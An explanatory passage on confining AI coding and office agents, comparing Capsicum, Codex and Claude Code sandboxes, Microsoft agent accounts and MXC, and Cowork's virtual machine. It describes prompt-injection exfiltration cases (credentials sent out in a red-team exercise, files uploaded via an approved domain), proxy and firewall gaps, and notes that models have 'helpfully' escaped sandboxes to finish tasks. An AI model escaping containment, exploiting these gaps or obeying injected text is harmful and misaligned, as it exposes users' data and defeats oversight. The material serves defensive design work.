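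*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues) builds on file descriptors because they already had most properties of capabilities. A process can switch itself into *capability mode*, and neither it nor any program it starts afterwards can leave. The kernel then refuses requests that rely on names shared across the system, such as full file paths and process numbers. The process can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives.

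An ordinary descriptor may still grant more access than its holder needs. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor can change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore wraps descriptors in capabilities that list the allowed operations, drawn from about 60 rights. When a program derives a new capability from an old one, the new one can have only a subset of the old one's rights, as attenuation requires. A process with a capability for a folder can open files inside it by name but can't use it to reach the folders above.

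| What the designers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Code needed to sandbox tcpdump, a network analysis tool | About ten lines |
| Code needed to sandbox the Chromium browser | About 100 lines |
| Speed of system calls that use capabilities | A few percent slower than the ordinary versions |
| Extra time to run gzip, a compression tool, in a sandbox | 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the size of the job |

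The other sandboxing methods that the team examined for Chromium needed from hundreds to 22,000 lines of code. These results counter the old worry that capabilities would be too slow or laborious for a Unix system, but they don't show how many real attacks Capsicum would have prevented.

The small numbers also come from programs whose source code the team could change. A program that expects to open files by full path fails in capability mode until somebody adapts it. Starting a program also required a modified loader, because ordinary programs contain the path of another file they need at launch. A coding agent runs whatever compilers, test tools and scripts a project happens to use, and few of those would work unchanged. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, Capsicum shipped as an "experimental" feature in FreeBSD 9.0. To demonstrate it, the developers adapted several Unix programs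 and libraries. Help Net Security's *Capsicum* lists a library for connecting sandboxed programs to powerboxes, which would let a user give a program access to more files while it runs.

### An agent with two references

References limit what an agent can reach, but not how it uses that access. Suppose the test fixer holds a reference to a private code folder so it can make the repair, and another that lets it post comments on a public bug tracker so it can report the repair. Injected text could lead it to leak the private code in a comment, even though both references work as intended and the tax documents remain safe.

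One response is to divide the work among subagents. The first could hold only a reference to strangers' bug reports, while a second edits the code and a third posts the result. Capability systems make it easy to create many holders of rights. The subagents still have to exchange information, though, and the first one's summary may pass an instruction injected in a bug report to the second.

The user can also narrow each reference, for example from posting anything on the bug tracker to adding one comment of limited length to one report. A harness could prepare this reference for the reporting step and withdraw it afterwards, much as Miller and colleagues advise programs to keep each reference tied to its purpose. The model would then have fewer chances to pick the wrong reference. It could still put the wrong text in the comment, a kind of attack that Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved capabilities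 cannot prevent in general.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes rules about combinations of rights. If an agent has read confidential material earlier in a session, the system can forbid it to send anything outside, even though it could normally do so. The system can also pause, narrow the agent's rights or refer the decision to a person. This addresses the leak directly, because the danger comes from using the two references together. But in the example, nearly everything the test fixer reads is private, so a strict rule would stop it from posting any report, and a loose one would depend on someone recognising which reports are safe.

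In Tallam's tests of the software that makes these decisions, delegated rights never exceeded the delegator's, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. The results show that such checks are fast and follow their policy. Tallam leaves testing with live agents to future work, so whether a policy can stop leaks without blocking useful work is still an open question.

### Needs that emerge during the work

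An agent can't always predict which references it will need. For example, the test fixer may trace the fault to a shared library outside the code folder. Giving it a reference to every folder it might need brings back the excess access that capabilities were supposed to remove.

In 2006, Miller criticised sandboxes that fix an ordinary program's permissions at launch, because the least authority the program needs changes as it runs. He proposed granting authority with each request instead. Users already identify many of the things a task involves. Someone who drags a tax folder into an agent's window and asks the agent to sort it has identified the folder, and the harness could turn that action into a reference without asking the user anything else. Capability systems can also give new references to a running program, as Capsicum does by sending descriptors to a sandbox.

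A powerbox works well as long as the user chooses the file. The user's selection is good evidence of what they want because it comes from outside the program that receives the file. If the agent names the file and the user only clicks Allow, the powerbox is just another permission prompt. If the harness grants whatever the agent asks for, injected text can choose the files again. A user might be willing to pick one missing receipt for the tax sorter, but few would want to select two hundred library files for the test fixer.

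A partial solution is to grant access to larger but still bounded resources. A reference to a whole project folder covers most of what a coding agent discovers while working there. Polaris gave standing access to libraries and fonts, which suggests that agents could have similar access to compilers and installed packages, preferably read-only. The harness would then have to involve the user only when the agent needs something outside these grants. For Codex, OpenAI decided against AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications that declare their needs in advance.

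The remaining difficulty is old software. The test fixer's tools will keep opening files by name for years, and nobody will rewrite them all to accept references. An operating system can instead keep the names and restrict which ones the agent's process tree can use.

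## Sandboxes around an agent's commands

A sandbox leaves ordinary programs unchanged and has the kernel deny some of their requests. The test fixer's compiler can still try to open any file, but it can open only those the sandbox's rules allow. Codex and Claude Code both offer such a sandbox, though only Codex turns it on by default. Both sandboxes confine only the commands an agent runs, and both leave most of the disk readable.

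### Restrictions that pass down the process tree

Suppose the model outputs a command to run a project's tests. The harness uses the user's settings to build a policy that sets which folders the command may write to, which it may read, and whether it may use the network. It then starts the command under that policy, and every program the command starts has the same limits. Wiesen describes these as constraints that "propagate down the process tree". If the tests launch a database, the database can't write outside the permitted folders, even if the harness has no record of it.

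Inheritance gives agents too much access in the first place, but here it works in the user's favour. A sandbox can only remove rights, so a command has the access that remains after every check:

access of the command = access of the user ∩ access the sandbox allows

On a Mac, the terminal's TCC permissions also limit what a sandboxed command can reach. A sandbox can keep a command out of the user's mail even if the terminal has Full Disk Access. But if the user has refused the terminal access to Documents, no sandbox setting can give the command access to that folder. The sandbox can only narrow the terminal's access, which is attenuation as in a capability system, applied to a process tree instead of a reference.

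The harness usually stays outside the sandbox, because it must contact the model and may need to start commands under different policies. If a command needs more than its policy allows, the harness can ask for approval and then run it without a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this is a weakness of Claude Code, since injected text or a tired user's approval can lead the harness to make an exception. Anthropic has also seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the sandbox has to hold even when nobody is attacking.

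### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

On macOS, both products use *Seatbelt*, a sandboxing framework built into the system. The harness starts a command with a profile, a list of rules about what the command may do. Codex generates the profile from the user's settings, so it can change the rules without altering any of the user's files.

On Linux, developers combine several tools to build sandboxes. One of them, *Bubblewrap*, gives a process its own view of the system. For example, it can present the disk as read-only except for the code folder, or remove network access. It does this with *namespaces*, a kernel feature that lets groups of processes see different sets of files, network connections or other processes.

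Landlock lets a process permanently give up file access without an administrator's help. According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's Landlock code let commands read everything but write only to listed folders. Codex also set a flag that prevents a command and any processes it starts from gaining further privileges, for instance by running a specially marked program that switches to another account.

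*Seccomp* filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It works well for broad bans, such as refusing every request to open a network connection, but poorly for rules about particular files.

| Tool | System | What it restricts | Use in Codex | Use in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | Files, network and other operations | Main tool | Main tool |
| Bubblewrap | Linux | Which parts of the system a process can see and change | Main tool | Main tool |
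| Landlock | Linux | File access | Fallback | Not in the documented design |
| Seccomp | Linux | Kinds of system call | Works alongside bubblewrap | Optional; blocks local connections between programs |

The mechanisms a sandbox combines can change quickly. In November 2025, Codex on Linux relied on Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists bubblewrap with seccomp, and Landlock only where compatibility requires it.

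A sandbox may also fail to start. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, the default security settings stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Codex does not run a command if the system can't enforce the sandbox policy. When the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though users can make it exit instead. The Codex default is safer because people who turned on a sandbox may not notice that it is missing.

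### The network proxy

Restrictions on files and on the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a compromised agent with an open network could send out the user's private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Blocking all network access is simple, but many jobs need some access, for example to download a software library.

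Claude Code therefore runs a *proxy*, a program that relays network traffic, outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command has no other route to the internet. When the command tries to contact a site, the proxy checks the site's name against the user's lists of allowed and blocked domains. If the site is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user. Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved site, which is inconvenient but safe.

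Codex's proxy is a separate option, so a user who turns on network access without it gives commands unrestricted access.

A proxy normally can't see inside encrypted traffic, so Claude Code's proxy relies on the site name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this to reach a site that isn't on the list. A connection that really does go to an approved site can also carry private data out, especially if the site lets anyone upload files. After data left Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, through an approved domain, the company began to describe approving a domain as granting access to every function available on it. Anthropic's own proxy failed in that case while the established sandboxing tools did not, which suggests that new code around a mature sandbox may well be the weakest part of the system.

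A proxy can also keep secrets from the commands that need them. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of an API key, and its proxy inserts the real key only in requests to approved sites. This follows the advice to keep copyable credentials in the harness. However, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the key, and that feature is still experimental.

### Why Codex needed its own sandbox on Windows

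Wiesen's May 2026 account of building the Codex sandbox for Windows shows how poorly existing permissions fit an agent. Windows can restrict an app, a user or a whole virtual machine, but the team wanted to restrict a changing set of programs working on the user's own files.

AppContainer did not suit Codex because nobody could write a sensible list of what Codex would need. Codex runs shells, the version-control program Git, Python, build tools and any other program the model might call.

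Windows Sandbox is more flexible because it runs ordinary software in a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. But a developer wants an agent to use the project, tools and settings already on the computer, and Codex would have had to connect these to the virtual machine or set them up again. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Integrity levels looked more promising. Windows assigns processes and files a trust label, and a process with a low label can't write to a file with a higher one, even if the file's access control list allows it. Codex could have run commands at the low level and given the project folder a low label, but then every other low-integrity program could have written there too. Wiesen considered this riskier than a rule that applied only to Codex.

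### Two checks for every write

The team instead created an identity for the sandbox. Windows identifies users, groups and login sessions by *security identifiers* (SIDs), but it also accepts SIDs that don't belong to any of these. Codex created one called *sandbox-write* and added it to the project folder's access control list.

Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. Programs that the command starts inherit this token, so the restriction passes down the tree. Under this kind of token, a write must pass two checks. The user must have permission to change the file, and so must at least one identity on a separate list in the token. If W is the set of identities allowed to write to a file, and L is the token's list, Windows allows the write only if

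user ∈ W and L ∩ W ≠ ∅

In Codex, L contains three identities: sandbox-write, the current login session, and Everyone (a built-in group that covers all users). If the test fixer runs in the code folder, the checks have the following results.

| File | Can the user write to it? | Can an identity on the token's list write to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test in the code folder | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Allowed |
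| A tax document | Yes | No | Refused |
| The project's Git records | Yes | No, Codex denies sandbox-write access | Refused |
| A file in the code folder that only an administrator can change | No | Yes, sandbox-write | Refused |
| A file in a shared folder open to Everyone | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

The second row shows the main achievement, which is that the agent can't change a document that the user can, even though both have the same account. The last row shows a gap. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, the sandbox can't fully protect folders that the Everyone group can write to, so Codex warns about them.

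This is about as close as ordinary Windows file permissions come to recognising an agent. But if the test fixer and the tax sorter shared an invented SID, each could write to any folder where that SID had write permission. Changing the rules is also slow, because Codex has to edit the access control lists of real files, whereas on a Mac it only has to generate a new profile.

### Why the firewall needed a separate user

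The first version of the sandbox did not require administrator rights, so it could not add rules to Windows Firewall. Instead, it changed settings in each command's environment, which stopped common tools from connecting if they respected those settings. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program with its own network code could ignore the settings. Unlike a command in Claude Code's sandbox, such a program had a direct route to the internet.

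The team therefore gave up the goal of avoiding administrator rights and looked for a firewall rule that would block only sandboxed commands. No available type of rule could do this. A rule for the user's account would also have cut off the user's browser and email. A rule for `codex.exe` would have blocked the harness but not the Git or Python processes it started. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the computer. Rules about addresses or ports restrict where traffic goes, so they could not single out traffic from the sandboxed process tree.

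The invented SID couldn't help either. The file system could use it to recognise the sandbox, but Windows Firewall does not match the identities on a token's restricted list.

Windows Firewall had no better way to identify an agent's commands, so OpenAI ran them under separate user accounts. With an administrator's approval, the setup program creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks outgoing connections from the first but not from the second. Both still use write-restricted tokens.

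Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's personal folder, so the new accounts couldn't read many of the files that developers' tools need. The setup program grants them read access to the real user's profile folder, the Windows folder and the folders where programs are installed. Separate accounts could have hidden the tax documents from the test fixer, but OpenAI deliberately restored most of the read access to keep ordinary tools working.

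The new accounts also complicated starting commands, because the harness, which runs as the real user, couldn't reliably start a process with a restricted token for a different user. It now starts a small helper program under the sandbox account, and the helper creates the restricted token and runs the command.

Some computers can't use this version, for example because an employer forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. Codex then falls back to the version without separate users, which has weaker network protection. Codex now also has an option to use Microsoft Execution Containers, according to Navigara's index of OpenAI's code changes. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces these containers as a preview of a common way for developers to confine agents.

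### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox was still optional in November 2026. Users turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. Anthropic's documentation described native Windows support as planned in May 2026, but in October Claude Code still ran commands on Windows without a sandbox.

| Default | Codex | Claude Code |
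|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off |
| *When the sandbox is on:* | | |
| Folders that commands can change | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all that the user can read | Almost all that the user can read |
| Network | Off | New domains need approval |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |

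The sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs and the programs those commands start. It doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages, which follow permission rules that the harness checks. It also doesn't cover local MCP servers or *hooks* (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), which run with the user's full access.

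If a user forbids reading the tax folder only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open it, but Claude's own Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the folder blocks both, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox. On 30 October 2026, Claude Code gained a setting that stops the built-in editing tools from changing anything outside the working folders.

Hooks have caused vulnerabilities. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that a project's files could make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The fix was to ignore a project's settings until the user agrees. A sandbox around shell commands would not have helped, because hooks run outside it.

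A sandbox must also protect its own settings, because a command that changed them could give later commands more access. Both products prevent commands from changing certain configuration files inside the project folder, even though the rest of the folder is writable.

According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, the shell sandbox is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs". The company advises people who turn off permission prompts to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate *sandbox runtime*. The runtime uses the same Seatbelt and bubblewrap restrictions but also covers Claude Code's built-in tools, hooks and MCP servers. Anthropic still describes it as a beta research preview.

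### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing* attributes this figure to use within Anthropic. Anthropic gives no sample size, and its developers may not be typical, but a large reduction is plausible because, in one of the sandbox's two modes, Claude Code automatically approves most sandboxed commands.

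The figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm, but it still matters for safety because people may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them.

The permission prompts that remain can be important because Claude may retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user first, and in auto mode another model decides. If the user has chosen to bypass permission prompts, the retry runs without asking. A rule that approves the command in advance also approves running it outside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries, which seems wise for an agent working unsupervised.

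### The February 2026 exercise

In February 2026, Anthropic tested what can happen when an agent can read secrets and send them out. In a controlled exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs.

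The result measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees or models fall for such tricks. The prompt worked because Anthropic's defences inside the model check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only limits outside the model would work in this situation: keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the transfer whatever the reason for it.

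Claude Code's sandbox provides only part of that protection by default. Commands can still read credential files, because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect. Claude Code normally prompts the user before a command contacts an unfamiliar site, but an employee who trusted the original request might approve that too. If the user bypasses permission prompts, commands can contact any site without warning unless a stricter network setting blocks it. Blocking access to the credential file is more reliable, provided the block covers both shell commands and the Read tool.

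### Reading the whole disk

With their default sandboxes on, Codex and Claude Code both make it much harder for the test fixer to damage the tax documents, but neither prevents it from reading them. They allow this because compilers and other tools read libraries and settings from all over the disk, and any missing file could make a job fail.

Blocking a command's network access doesn't keep the contents of a file on the computer. If a command prints a tax document, the harness sends the text to the company that runs the model, and the model may then pass it to an MCP server that the sandbox doesn't cover.

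Users can choose narrower rules. Codex has *permission profiles*, a beta feature that combines file and network rules under one name. One example in OpenAI's documentation denies access to the whole disk, then allows the workspace and a minimal set of system files. Claude Code has a setting that stops commands from accessing the user's other files. Either would do much to keep the test fixer away from the tax folder, but users must find these options and accept that some tools may stop working.

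### One policy for different tasks

A sandbox applies the same policy throughout a session, whatever the agent is doing. Suppose the user starts a Claude Code session in a directory that contains both the code folder and the tax folder, then has one subagent repair the test and another sort the documents. Both subagents use the parent session's sandbox configuration, so commands from either can change files in either folder.

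Starting two sessions, each in its own folder, is better. In Codex, the user could also write a separate permission profile for each job. For shell commands, this comes fairly close to the separation the user expected. But a profile can only set file access to read, write or deny. Write access includes deletion, so a profile that lets the tax sorter rename documents also lets it delete them.

Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder if it is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Otherwise it recommends read-only access. The tax folder probably isn't under version control, so the tax sorter couldn't begin until the user gave it more access.

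Claude Code can grant network access for less than a session. In auto mode, Claude lists the extra sites a command needs, and another model reviews the list together with the command. If that model approves, only that command can reach the sites, and only while it runs. The short duration is admirable, but the policy still depends on the judgement of both models.

The effects of a command can last longer than its sandbox. OpenAI warns that other people or programs may later run a file that an agent changed, without the original restrictions. For example, the test fixer may edit a test inside a sandbox, and the user may then run that test in an ordinary terminal with full access to the tax documents. The user therefore still needs to review the changes before running them.

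### Tools that need an exemption

Some software needs access that the sandbox doesn't allow. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a Mac user described using Codex to catalogue 148 video and image files. The user had limited Codex to certain project folders. Ordinary video-processing tools worked within those limits, but MLX Whisper, which transcribes speech, failed because it couldn't use the Mac's graphics processor (GPU) from inside the Codex sandbox.

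Codex asked to run the transcription outside the sandbox. This worked once the user agreed, but the user had wanted the whole process to run without supervision. The user wasn't sure which layer of macOS or Codex was responsible. The program lacked only access to the GPU, but the available solution also removed the sandbox's other restrictions, including limits on changing files across the disk, which transcription doesn't require.

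A smaller omission caused a similar problem for programmers using the Mojo language. *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS* traces the crash to a rule that stopped the compiler from reading the sizes of the processor's memory caches. These are hardly sensitive, but the compiler could not run without them. Sandbox developers can't easily predict such needs, because no user would think to list them.

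Claude Code's documentation names several other incompatible tools, including Docker. Users can exempt particular commands, which then run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends first checking whether allowing access to one more folder or network domain would be enough. It also warns against broad exemptions, because an exempted tool may take its instructions from a project file that Claude can edit. In that case, exempting the tool also means trusting whatever Claude writes in the file.

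A sandboxed command may also bypass the sandbox indirectly by having an outside program act on its behalf, which makes that program a potential confused deputy. On macOS, Claude Code therefore blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one app control another. Some tools need these messages to work, but allowing them also lets a command start apps outside the sandbox.

As a more drastic alternative, the Mac user with the video files had in mind a separate computer for the agent, with only its development tools and replaceable copies of the project data.

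## Separate accounts, sessions and virtual machines for agents

Running an agent on a separate computer keeps it away from the files on the user's own machine. Giving the agent its own user account on the same machine is cheaper and provides part of that separation. Operating systems have kept users' files separate for decades, so the kernel needs no new kind of rule. The agent becomes a principal, so it can be named in a folder's access control list and in logs.

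A sandbox starts with the user's access and removes some of it. A separate account starts with very little, and someone adds to it:

access of the agent = access open to every account ∪ access shared with the agent's account

If the user forgets to add the tax folder to a sandbox's list of forbidden locations, the agent can read it. With a separate account, forgetting to share the code folder stops the agent from doing its job, which the user soon notices. Codex already runs its Windows commands under local accounts, but OpenAI did this to support firewall rules and restored most of the read access.

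### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft announced agent accounts in October 2025 together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows applications. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions and the applications it operates run under a separate standard account without administrator rights. The user can share files with this account as they would with another person who uses the PC. Agents must also be signed by a trusted source, so that Windows can block any that turn out to be harmful.

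The account comes with an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, as if a second person were signed in to the PC. The agent can work there while the user carries on working, and it has only a limited view of the user's desktop. The user can watch the agent's progress and take over at any time. Microsoft chose a session because it is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox.

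Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes what the account could reach in the preview.

| Resource | Access of the agent's account |
|---|---|
| Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos | Read and write; from December 2025, Windows asks for consent by default |
| The rest of the user's profile folder | Limited; the user has to authorise more |
| Folders that all signed-in accounts can use | Allowed |
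| Applications installed for all users | Allowed |

At first, switching the feature on gave an agent access to all six folders in the first row, and the only way to revoke that access was to switch the feature off. Those folders hold much of what people keep on a PC, very likely including their tax documents. The agent's account still exposed less than an ordinary terminal, because browser data and access keys are usually stored elsewhere in the user's profile.

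The December builds added a settings page for each agent, where the user can always allow access to the six folders, have Windows ask every time, or never allow it. According to Microsoft's description, each choice applies to all six folders, so a user who lets an agent tidy Downloads also lets it change Documents.

One agent's permissions don't apply to another. If the test fixer and the tax sorter were different products, the user could deny permission to the first and grant it to the second. TCC can't separate two agents in one terminal this way. The same builds ran *agent connectors*, which are MCP servers registered with Windows, inside the workspace by default. The Codex and Claude Code sandboxes don't cover local MCP servers.

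Because the agent's programs run under its own account, Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. If the agent deleted a tax document, a log that records the account behind each deletion would show the agent's account. Under Microsoft's design principles, agents must also produce logs of their activities, and Windows should be able to verify these with a tamper-evident audit log, but the description of the preview includes no such log. The principles also call for permissions that are "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six large folders meets none of these criteria.

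Another of Microsoft's principles is that an agent must never have more access than the user who started it. This would prevent the confused deputy problem in Siu and colleagues' salary example, where an employee used a company agent to read records the employee was not allowed to see. It would not stop injected text from leading an agent to files the user can open.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

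Copilot Actions is Microsoft's own agent. In June 2026, the company introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) for other developers, an open-source system for confining code that an agent writes or runs. The developer declares which files the code may read or change, which network destinations it may contact, and whether it may use things like the clipboard. MXC translates the declaration into whatever controls the operating system offers.

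Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent has to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it shouldn't modify that configuration, even if doing so looks like the fastest way to finish. The declared policy lets the agent edit the code and read the configuration, but doesn't include permission to modify the configuration. The agent can't add permissions because the policy is outside its control.

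Microsoft offers two main kinds of containment on Windows. *Process isolation* runs code in a restricted process within the user's session. It starts quickly, which suits a coding agent that runs many short commands. *Session isolation* gives the agent a separate session and account, and is meant for long jobs that run alongside the user's work.

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced both through the source code. Process isolation normally builds on AppContainer, the Windows sandbox that OpenAI rejected because nobody could list in advance what Codex would need. MXC relies on developers to write such a list. In return, the container gets an identity that Windows Firewall recognises, so a rule can block its traffic without affecting other programs. OpenAI's invented SID did not allow this. The container also gets a fresh set of environment variables, so an API key that the user set in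 the terminal doesn't pass to the agent's code.

Session isolation goes through these steps:

1. Windows creates a new account for the agent.
2. MXC shares the folders that the developer's policy lists.
3. Windows starts a session for the new account, and the agent's code runs there.
4. When the work ends, Windows stops the session, and MXC has the account removed.

The new account has a different security identifier (SID) from the user's, so Windows by default denies it access to the user's profile folder, personal settings and stored secrets. Holmwood could not determine what else the account can reach, because the Windows component that creates it had not been released.

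When Windows gives the agent access to a folder, it also gives access to everything below it, so sharing the top level of a drive would give it access to nearly the whole disk. MXC's developers added a filter that drops requests for drive roots and major system folders such as Program Files. In code comments, they call the filter an "emergency mitigation", to be deleted once Windows itself handles such requests properly.

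Windows can give an isolated session either a local identity, known only to that PC, or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts. Windows attributes everything the session does to that identity. A local identity is enough to keep an agent out of a folder. An Entra identity would also let administrators apply one set of rules to the agent on every machine it uses, and withdraw its access centrally. The first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so an agent that needed to click through an application could not use these sessions.

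### Is MXC a security boundary?

During the preview, Microsoft warned in the project's public code that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI Agents* reported in June. Microsoft added that some of the policies the software generated were "overly permissive".

The team removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 the next day, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's running notes on the project. The containment methods didn't change when the warning was removed. Some of the preview's weaknesses had already been fixed by then. MXC on Windows could now block access to particular folders, and on Linux and macOS a program that ignored the network proxy could no longer reach anything. But MXC on a Mac still couldn't limit traffic by site name, and the virtual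 machine options were still experimental. The notes therefore still recommend MXC as a guard against accidents, but not against a determined attacker.

Some developers on the forum Hacker News valued having one policy for three operating systems, since setting up each system's sandbox correctly is hard. Others distrusted such a large body of new code, and one claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) sensibly advises against reading general availability as a security certification. A version number shows that Microsoft will support the product, but is little evidence of how well it withstands attack. Microsoft made a stronger promise, at least on paper, about the agent workspace, which it said rests on recognised security boundaries that the company would defend under its usual servicing rules.

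Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw support MXC, and that Claude Code is due to follow. In October, Microsoft said two of the features that matter most to employers were coming "soon": Entra support for telling agent activity from human activity, and policies for managing MXC through Intune, its service for administering company devices.

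### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine separates an agent more thoroughly than an account does, because the agent's commands run on a different operating system kernel. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a shell command and judge whether to allow it. Anthropic did not expect office workers to do this, so it wanted a boundary that does not depend on their judgment.

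Cowork's virtual machine runs Linux, with its own files and processes. The user selects a workspace folder, and Cowork *mounts* it, making it appear inside the virtual machine. Cowork also mounts Claude's own settings folder. The agent's commands can't reach anything else on the computer. If the user mounts only the tax folder, a command that names the code folder fails because that folder doesn't exist inside the virtual machine. The mount works like a capability because the user has handed over one folder and the agent can't reach others by naming them.

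Anthropic offers three access modes: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third suits the tax sorter better than Codex's write access, which always includes deletion. An agent could presumably still overwrite a document with something worthless, though. Cowork has to resolve links between folders before it checks a path, because a link inside an approved folder may lead outside it. Company administrators can limit which folders employees may mount.

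The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the system's store for passwords and keys, so an agent that reads every file in the virtual machine will not find the user's password. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights that works only for that session, and revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own login.

### Moving the agent loop and MCP servers outside

In the first version, the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic valued this because, unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception.

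If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all, so Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left the commands running inside the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine has crashed. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to the commands. That seems fair for the commands, but the agent loop again runs outside the virtual machine with the user's access, and users now depend on it never to run the agent's code there.

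Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to talk to databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to permit. This is consistent with Claude Desktop and convenient for users, but it makes the claim about mounted folders narrower than it sounds, because a file server on the host may be able to open the code folder for an agent whose own commands can't access it.

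### The case of the approved domain

Cowork also restricts the network, allowing the virtual machine to contact only approved domains. An outside researcher reported a case in which this failed. Claude followed hidden instructions in a workspace file and uploaded other workspace files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own API, an approved destination that Cowork can't work without.

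The virtual machine worked as its designers intended. The agent never reached a file outside the workspace or a site outside the allowlist. But its permissions to read the user's files and contact Anthropic were together enough for the theft.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that examines requests to its API and passes only those carrying the machine's own session token, so a request on behalf of any other account fails. The check had to run inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where a request's origin can be determined. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

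The first proxy had the same kind of flaw as Tymshare's compiler. It checked the name of the destination but not whose authority the request used. The repaired version links the destination to that authority.

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants every function that anyone can reach through it. If a company approves a code-hosting site so that the test fixer can download libraries, and the site also accepts uploads, the agent may be able to publish the company's code there. A filter that checks only the site's name can't allow the downloads and block the uploads. Anthropic could make that kind of distinction because it runs the service and issues the tokens. For someone else's site, a company would have to build a similar check, use credentials that allow only downloads, or do without the site. Download-only credentials would not have helped in Cowork's case, because the upload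 used the attacker's credentials.

### Setup, visibility and shared folders

Separating an agent from its user takes more work than running it in a terminal. On Windows, only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent features, which then apply to everyone who uses the PC. The preview also had minor faults that came from treating software as another user of the PC. A PC would not go to sleep during an active conversation with Copilot, and a user who tried to shut it down could see a warning that someone else was still using it. On some company machines, agent accounts left profiles behind after they closed, a problem Microsoft was working on.

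The agent's account also lacks anything the user has installed only for their own account. This matters little for editing documents but more for software development, because developers' computers are full of personal tools and settings. An administrator can install applications just for the agent, which helps keep other applications away from it but means maintaining a second set.

Virtual machines can also hide programs from the *endpoint detection and response* software that many companies use to watch for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, which appears to the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but accepts that these don't replace live monitoring. An ordinary Windows account should cause less trouble because its processes run on the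 host's kernel.

A virtual machine in the cloud isolates the agent even more. In Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a disposable PC in Microsoft's data centres, so problems there don't directly affect the user's machine. This suits a company with many agents and centrally stored files, but someone who wants an agent to sort one folder of receipts would first have to upload it.

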